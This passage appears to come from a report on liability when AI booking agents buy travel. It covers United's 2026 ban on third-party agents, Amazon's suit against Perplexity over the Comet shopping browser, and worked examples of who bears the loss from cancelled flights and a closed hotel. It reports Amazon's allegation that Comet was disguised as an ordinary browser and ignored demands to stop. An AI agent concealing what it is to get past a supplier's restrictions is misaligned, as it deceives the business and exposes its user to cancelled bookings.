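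The definition of an AI agent includes assistants and AI-enabled browsers that take "autonomous or semi-autonomous action". It applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so a traveller who approves every step is still in breach. The definition also mentions searching, but Corry (2026), in *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights*, reported that travellers may still use AI to find and compare flights if a person completes checkout and check-in. Schlappig warned that the broad wording could also cover tools that search for seats bought with miles.

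United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) announced that its restriction on what it describes as unauthorised personal agents would apply through travel agencies and aggregators as well as on United's own website and app. A traveller whose agent buys the ticket from an online agency therefore has the same problem as one whose agent logs in to United.

United can cancel bookings that break the rule. According to Corry, it can do so without notice, but it will honour bookings completed before 11 November.

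The airline gave two main reasons. Sharing a password with an agent can expose personal data and lead to unwanted purchases, account changes or spent miles. Agents might also break federal aviation rules, because check-in requires a person to confirm that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (CBS News, 2026) reported the same concerns.

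United also has a commercial motive. *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026) reported that the airline's chief executive, Scott Kirby, does not want agents to become a new layer between United and its passengers, and that automated flight searches already cost the airline money. Five months before the ban, Glenn Hollister, a United sales executive, told a conference in Miami that airlines must not "give away the keys to the kingdom" (Aviation Daily, 2026). He cited the hotel industry as a warning because he thought it had given online travel agencies too much power.

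The stated reasons are real but don't justify the whole ban, and the commercial motive explains the breadth of United's clause better than security does. The dangerous goods rule concerns check-in, where a person could confirm it even if software had bought the ticket. The password problem is serious for agents that log in as the customer, but a connection that never reveals the password would solve it. Among other airlines, Southwest has built a plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights and continue to its website, while Delta offers its own assistant and, like United, does not let outside agents book.

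### Amazon v. Perplexity

A supplier that bans agents can also sue the company behind one. Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with a built-in shopping agent. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as an ordinary browser and ignored demands to stop. Perplexity replied that an agent should have the same access as the user who sends it, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business.

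The judge based the provisional order of March 2026 on a finding that Amazon would probably succeed under federal and state laws on unauthorised computer access. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court soon put the order on hold. By June, neither court had made a final ruling on the claims.

If Amazon's view prevails, a hotel or airline that has forbidden agents could sue the front-end company even without a contract between them, and the traveller's login would be no defence. If Perplexity's view prevails, the supplier would have to rely mainly on its contract with the traveller, who would bear the first loss when the supplier enforced it. The case does not decide who compensates a traveller whose booking the supplier cancels.

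### When one supplier cancels

Suppose an airline with a clause like United's discovers that an agent bought the couple's flights to Madeira and cancels them a week before departure. Without a package, the couple would lose the same amount as if the airline had become insolvent, which is €900 if new flights cost that much, or up to €2,400 if no seats are left. A refund of the €700 fare would reduce either loss.

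The refund is uncertain. US refund rules protect passengers whose flight the airline cancels, but here the flight leaves as planned without the couple. They could try a chargeback for a service not provided, and the airline would cite the clause. A European court might well find that clause unfair to a consumer, especially if the airline kept the fare.

United treats its own pricing mistakes more generously. If it cancels a ticket sold at a mistaken fare, it refunds the price and reimburses reasonable expenses the buyer incurred in reliance on the ticket, which could include a non-refundable hotel, according to wording quoted in View from the Wing's *United Airlines Change Means They Can Ban Customers Who Complain Too Much*. Reports of the AI clause mention no similar promise, so a passenger who bought a mistaken fare may be better off than one whose agent paid full price. United is harsher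 with customers who buy tickets on flights that are likely to be late and then claim for the delay. It reserves the right to close their accounts and take away their miles, according to The Points Guy.

If the trip is a package, the organiser bears this loss. Its claim for redress against the airline would probably fail, because the airline would argue that the organiser's own agent caused the cancellation. Under the new seven-day rule, the organiser could at least demand the €700 back if it had paid the airline itself. The rule makes no exception for a breach of the supplier's terms, but the airline would argue that cancelling one ticket is not cancelling a service.

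If the bundle is not a package, the couple's best claim is against the front-end company, because a careful human agent would not buy a ticket that the airline had said it might cancel. The company can keep a list of suppliers that refuse AI agents and hand those checkouts to the traveller, as Vayo does. With United, it should hand over before the AI agent starts filling in the form, because United's clause covers supervised actions. The traveller's part in the breach may reduce the claim, and outside Europe a liability cap in the terms of use may leave little of it.

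### The closed hotel, paid for in two ways

In failure B, the couple paid €1,400 for the closed hotel and €2,000 for its replacement. Assume that the front-end company earns a 15% commission (€210), the hotel's share is €1,190, and the bundle is not a package.

**The front-end company is the merchant of record.** The couple ask their issuer for a chargeback, and the company loses €1,400. It then tries to claim back the €1,190 it sent to the hotel. If the hotel pays, the company loses only its commission. If the hotel is insolvent, the company also loses the €1,190, although it did nothing wrong and may never have been a party to the contract for the room. The couple still have to pursue the hotel for the other €600. If they used a British credit card, they can try to claim under section 75, but the issuer will object that they paid an intermediary.

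**If the hotel is the merchant of record**, the chargeback takes €1,400 from the hotel, and the front-end company pays nothing. If the hotel is insolvent, its acquirer bears the loss. A couple with a British credit card can claim the €600 from the card issuer, because they paid the business that broke the contract. Couples without one must claim it from the hotel.

If the bundle is a package and the front-end company is its organiser, the company owes the couple €2,000 whether it or the hotel took the payment. If the company was the merchant of record, it has received €1,400 and paid the hotel €1,190, so paying the couple leaves it €1,790 short until the hotel reimburses it. If the hotel took the payment and the couple obtain a chargeback first, the organiser has to pay only the remaining €600. If the organiser reimburses the whole €2,000 first, the couple should not claim the same money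 through the card, and the organiser is left with a claim against the hotel.

A solvent hotel should bear the whole €2,000 in every version, provided somebody pursues it for the last €600. The table shows who bears the loss if the hotel is insolvent and its creditors receive nothing. The company's share includes the lost commission.

| | Front-end company as merchant of record | Hotel as merchant of record |
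|---|---|---|
| No package, ordinary card | Front-end company €1,400, couple €600 | Hotel's acquirer €1,400, couple €600 |
| No package, British credit card | The same, unless section 75 applies despite the intermediary | Hotel's acquirer €1,400, card issuer €600 |
| Package, with the front-end company as organiser | Front-end company €2,000 | Hotel's acquirer €1,400 and front-end company €600 after a chargeback; front-end company €2,000 if it reimburses the couple first |

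The company behind a personal agent is normally in the right-hand column, because the hotel charges the traveller's card. Unless the trip is a package, the company pays nothing in failure B, which gives such companies a good reason not to handle the payment.
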